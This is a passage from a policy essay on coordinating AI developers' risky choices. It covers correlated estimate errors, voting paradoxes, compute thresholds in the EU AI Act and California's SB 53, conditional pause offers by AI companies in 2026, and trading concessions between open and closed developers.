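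Information that helps one developer decide whether to take a step may help another take a different step. A company might warn its rivals by explaining how its agents found software flaws. A rival that publishes its models' weights could then use the explanation to build similar agents and release them. Harm is more likely when the shared information makes a capability easier to reproduce, so incident reports and test results are probably safer to share than training methods.

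Companies may avoid even the safer kinds of sharing because they fear antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the possibility of a case can deter them, whether or not the fear is well founded. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to clarify what safety cooperation the law permits.

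Agreeing on the facts would not settle every disagreement. Two developers could agree on how many criminals would misuse an open model and still disagree about whether that misuse is worse than a few companies controlling the best models.

A developer can correct its own estimate without communicating with others, but it has to know how its errors on different steps are related. If errors are standard normal, the most optimistic of five developers overestimates the value of a step by 1.16 on average. If a developer's errors on two steps have a correlation of 0.5, the developer most optimistic about the first step also overestimates the second by 0.58 on average. A company that is alone in wanting to publish weights therefore has some reason to doubt its enthusiasm for a larger training run.

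To do this properly for five steps, a developer would need to know how many others could take each step, how large the errors on each step tend to be, and the correlations for all ten pairs of steps. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do the calculation even for one step.

### Voting on each step

Developers who disagree about what is true can still adopt a shared rule for making decisions. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this remedy as "comply in action, defy in thought". In one version, everyone able to take a step votes on it and obeys the majority. This works well for a single step. With five developers and a step worth −1, a majority approves the step only 3.1% of the time, but if each developer acts alone, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one takes it.

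Now suppose three developers vote on three steps: a larger training run, open weights, and agents that work unattended. Each developer accepts two of the steps and rejects the third:

| Developer | Larger run | Open weights | Unattended agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| G | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| H | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

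Each step passes by two votes to one, so the group adopts all three, although no developer wanted all three. The adopted package is more permissive than each developer's own choice, because it includes the two steps that developer accepted and the one it rejected.

The philosopher Philip Pettit called this kind of result the discursive dilemma, generalising a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described in courts with several judges. In the standard example, a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge thinks both are true, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and a third accepts only that the defendant did what the contract forbade. A majority supports each point, so the defendant seems to owe damages, yet two of the three judges would find in his favour.

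In 2002 Pettit and Christian List proved that no voting method can meet all of these natural conditions: it gives each voter equal weight, treats every question in the same way, and always produces complete and consistent answers, whatever consistent views the voters hold.

The problem need not be rare. If each of three developers rejects one of the three steps at random, the chance that the group approves all three is 22%. With five developers it is 37%, and with 21 it is 83%, because a majority is unlikely to reject any one step. These figures assume that every developer accepts exactly two steps. If each accepted only one, step-by-step voting would tend to block all three.

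In the example, voting may even be worse than no coordination. If F, G and H each acted alone, all three steps would still happen, but no single developer would train a larger model, publish its weights and let its agents run unattended. A developer that defers to the votes would go along with all three. This matters for dangers that arise only when one developer goes too far on all three.

### Voting on packages or letting one party decide

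The developers could vote on whole packages instead. If a developer that accepts two steps would also accept either one alone, each single step has two supporters, each pair has one, and the full package has none. A majority would therefore accept any single step, but no package of two or more.

It might still be unable to choose which one. Suppose F ranks the larger run first, then open weights, then unattended agents. G ranks agents first, then the run, then weights, and H ranks weights first, then agents, then the run. A majority then prefers the run to weights, a majority prefers weights to agents, and a majority prefers agents to the run, so each option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting has well-known problems and that another procedure might be better.

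The number of possible packages also grows quickly with each added step. Three yes-or-no steps allow eight packages and five allow 32. Distinguishing six levels of release or five of autonomy would add more.

It is also unclear who should vote. In the previous section's example, four developers could afford the largest training runs and 20 could publish a strong model's weights. The four would vote on training and the 20 on publication, but a package covering both has no obvious electorate. If only the four voted, any company that never acquired the means for large runs because it thought them too dangerous would be excluded. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether the people whom a decision affects should have a vote.

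Giving the whole decision to one party avoids both inconsistency and cycles. To show that almost any single decider would lift the curse, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a rule that the tallest person able to take a step decides for everyone. But such a rule inherits that person's errors. The table compares the methods for five developers and two steps that are each worth −1, with independent errors:

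| Method | A given step goes ahead | At least one of the two does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer acts alone | 57.8% | 82.2% | 33.5% |
| One party decides both steps | 15.9% | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| Majority vote on each step | 3.1% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Developers act on their average estimate | 1.3% | 2.5% | 0.02% |

If each step is harmful on its own, voting step by step is far more accurate than a single decider, and the discursive dilemma is worth accepting. A single decider, or a vote on packages, makes more sense when the danger comes from combining the steps.

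A government is the most likely single decision-maker. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Such a body could consider a model's abilities, release and autonomy together. But its mistakes would affect every company at once, and it would have no power over foreign developers. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the country with the most favorable view of a step is the most likely to allow it.

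Existing institutions do not yet decide such questions for the industry. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Since the companies police themselves, deferring to the accord would not lift the curse.

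### Laws that measure training compute

Legislators have mostly avoided packages and started from one number. Both the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | The model counts as a "frontier model" |
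| Other criteria | The model's capabilities, and a list of factors such as its size and training data | Annual revenue above $500 million brings extra duties |
| Flexibility | Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold | A state department recommends changes to the definitions each year |

The EU figure appears in the European Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces. A developer can escape the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. The factors it must consider, as adopted in 2024, include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the model's autonomy,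 the tools it can use, and how many businesses and people use it (SpringLex, *Annex XIII*, 2024). The list covers at least part of four of the five dimensions but gives no weights for combining them.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's (DLA Piper, 2025). On Denain and Wu's cost assumptions, a run at California's threshold would cost about $120 million to $560 million. The revenue test adds a measure of company size, which is not a dimension of permissiveness. The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update these definitions (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

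The thresholds in the two laws only determine who has further duties, and neither law caps compute. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency by requiring the largest developers to write, follow and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

A compute threshold can miss a developer that is cautious on compute but permissive on release. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 roughly matched xAI's Grok 4, but Epoch AI's speculative figures imply that training it took only about 5 × 10^24 operations, below both the EU and SB 53 thresholds. The European Commission could still designate such a model, but under SB 53's present definition it would not count as a frontier model, however capable it was.

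### Whether a limit on one dimension moves the risk

A binding cap might change what developers do on other dimensions. In the earlier scoring example, developer X scored 9 for compute and 1 for release breadth, and the danger of misuse was the product of the two. If a law capped compute at 4 and X changed nothing else, its misuse score and its escape score, which depended on compute alone, would both fall from 9 to 4. But suppose X could no longer sell access to a leading model and published its weights instead. With a release score of 9, its misuse score would rise to 36.

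The two laws impose no cap, so they provide no evidence on whether companies would react like this. The closest real case is US export controls on chips. Chinese developers have published weights and distilled American models, as one would expect if the controls moved risk towards release. But they might have done so without the controls, and there is no group of Chinese developers with plentiful chips to compare them with.

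One proposal would deliberately move activity from research to use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. In one illustration, this research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers could then use, and misuse, existing models much more, but stronger models would arrive later. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year, but they do not think that would be enough on its own.

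A limit aimed at one dimension can also reduce risk on another. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. If they are right, limiting compute at the leading companies would limit what others could publish. The effect would weaken as open developers came to rely more on their own research.

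### Offers to slow down if everyone else does

In 2026 the leading companies began to give conditional support to limits on their own progress. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Its request concerns the pace of automated research, which is closest to the capability target, and does not address open weights or access tiers.

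Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Hassabis had taken a similar position in January. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records that he answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing.

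The Future of Life Institute noted in July that all such offers to pause depended on companies stopping at the same time on "identical and verifiable terms", and that no company had promised to move first. The offers also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. By September, the New York State Assembly (2026) had published a call for the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with outside parties checking compliance.

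Whether companies need such guarantees depends on how dangerous it is to continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but a company that slows alone loses ground. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees, arguing in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the situation is so dangerous that stopping alone is rational, and that one company stopping would make it easier for others to follow.

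Two companies have since taken limited steps on their own. OpenAI paused some training in August. In November Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delay the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, proposes for the law. These steps suggest that companies can show some restraint without a guarantee from their rivals, but not that they would accept a long pause.

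Identical terms would burden some developers more than others. A joint halt to larger training runs would be expensive for OpenAI, which has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone. It might have little effect on Moonshot or DeepSeek, which may not be able to afford such runs anyway. A joint ban on open weights would burden Moonshot and DeepSeek more, because it would take away their main way of releasing models, while OpenAI and Anthropic could continue to sell access to their strongest models.

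A company's position in the race also matters, because if every company stops at its present level, the leader stays ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a pause mechanism days after it had reportedly filed to go public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down.

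If only the leading developers paused, the best open models would match theirs in about four months at the pace of 2026, and anyone could then download capabilities the leaders had held back. Anthropic expressed a similar fear in its remark about "the weakest protections" setting the pace. A pause among the developers with the most compute would therefore also need some agreement on releasing models.

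### Trading concessions across dimensions

Different costs make identical terms hard to agree on, but they also create opportunities to trade. Here is an invented example with a closed company that sells access to large models and an open company that publishes smaller ones. Each rule applies to both of them, and each company values the added safety from each rule at 5:

| Rule for both companies | Closed company's cost | Open company's cost | Benefit to each | Closed company's result | Open company's result |
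|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No larger training runs | 8 | 1 | 5 | −3 | +4 |
| No open weights | 1 | 8 | 5 | +4 | −3 |
| Both rules | 9 | 9 | 10 | +1 | +1 |

The closed company would refuse the first rule and the open company would refuse the second. Both would accept the two rules together, because each gets a concession it values in return for making a difficult one. Legislators often trade votes this way, which political scientists call logrolling.

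A less demanding deal would make little difference today. The closed company could promise only to keep its weights closed, and the open company only to avoid larger runs, at a sacrifice of 1 each. These sacrifices are small because neither company was likely to do what it is giving up, though the deal might prevent a later change of strategy.

Some small concessions would change what companies do without stopping open developers from publishing models or closed ones from selling them. An open developer could wait a few months before publishing a model that is good at hacking, while a closed developer gives software makers early access to a similar model so that they can fix flaws in their products. Anthropic already offered free usage for this purpose in April.

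Deals like these depend on mixed profiles. If one developer were more permissive than another on every dimension, most rules that applied equally to both would restrict it more, and its rival would have little to offer in return. When each developer is more permissive on some dimensions, each does something the other would like it to stop, so the lack of a clear ranking may make an agreement easier.

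The deal would be harder to enforce against the open company, however. If the closed company started a larger run, the open company could respond by publishing weights again. The closed company could likewise resume training if the open company published first, but nobody could recall the published model. The closed company would therefore probably want stronger guarantees before it made its concession.

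Antitrust law could be another obstacle. Felstead's concerns about cooperation between AI companies include limits on output and the division of markets. A deal in which one company gives up open models and another gives up larger ones could look like both. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and need government support, so companies may not be able to make such trades by themselves.

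### Why simple rules are still attractive

Rules that limit a single dimension leave less to argue about and are easier to check, especially rules about training compute, the only dimension with a numerical scale, because a company can prove that it has complied. To limit overall permissiveness, a regulator would first have to decide how much compute is equivalent to a wider release, and every company would have a reason to argue for weights that favoured its own profile.

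Checking compute is still difficult. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company has a huge incentive to continue secretly while others pause. The audits that Larsen and Dean propose would help, as would the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has let work inside the company. Amodei calls using such evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. They could easily confirm that a company had waited 14 days before using a new model for research, but would find it much harder to confirm that its agents had "appropriate" autonomy.

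Separate limits on each dimension have the same weakness as separate votes. Suppose one law caps the size of training runs, another allows open weights, and a third allows unattended agents. A developer could then train a model at the cap, release its weights, and let it run as an unattended agent without breaking any law, even if every legislator would have rejected that combination.

A rule can restrict a combination of practices without scoring developers on overall permissiveness. It might allow a developer to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to publish its weights, but not both. An auditor could check the training compute and the release of weights separately, without deciding which is more permissive. The threshold would have to fall as training methods improved, because Kimi K2.5 was trained with only about a twentieth of that many operations.
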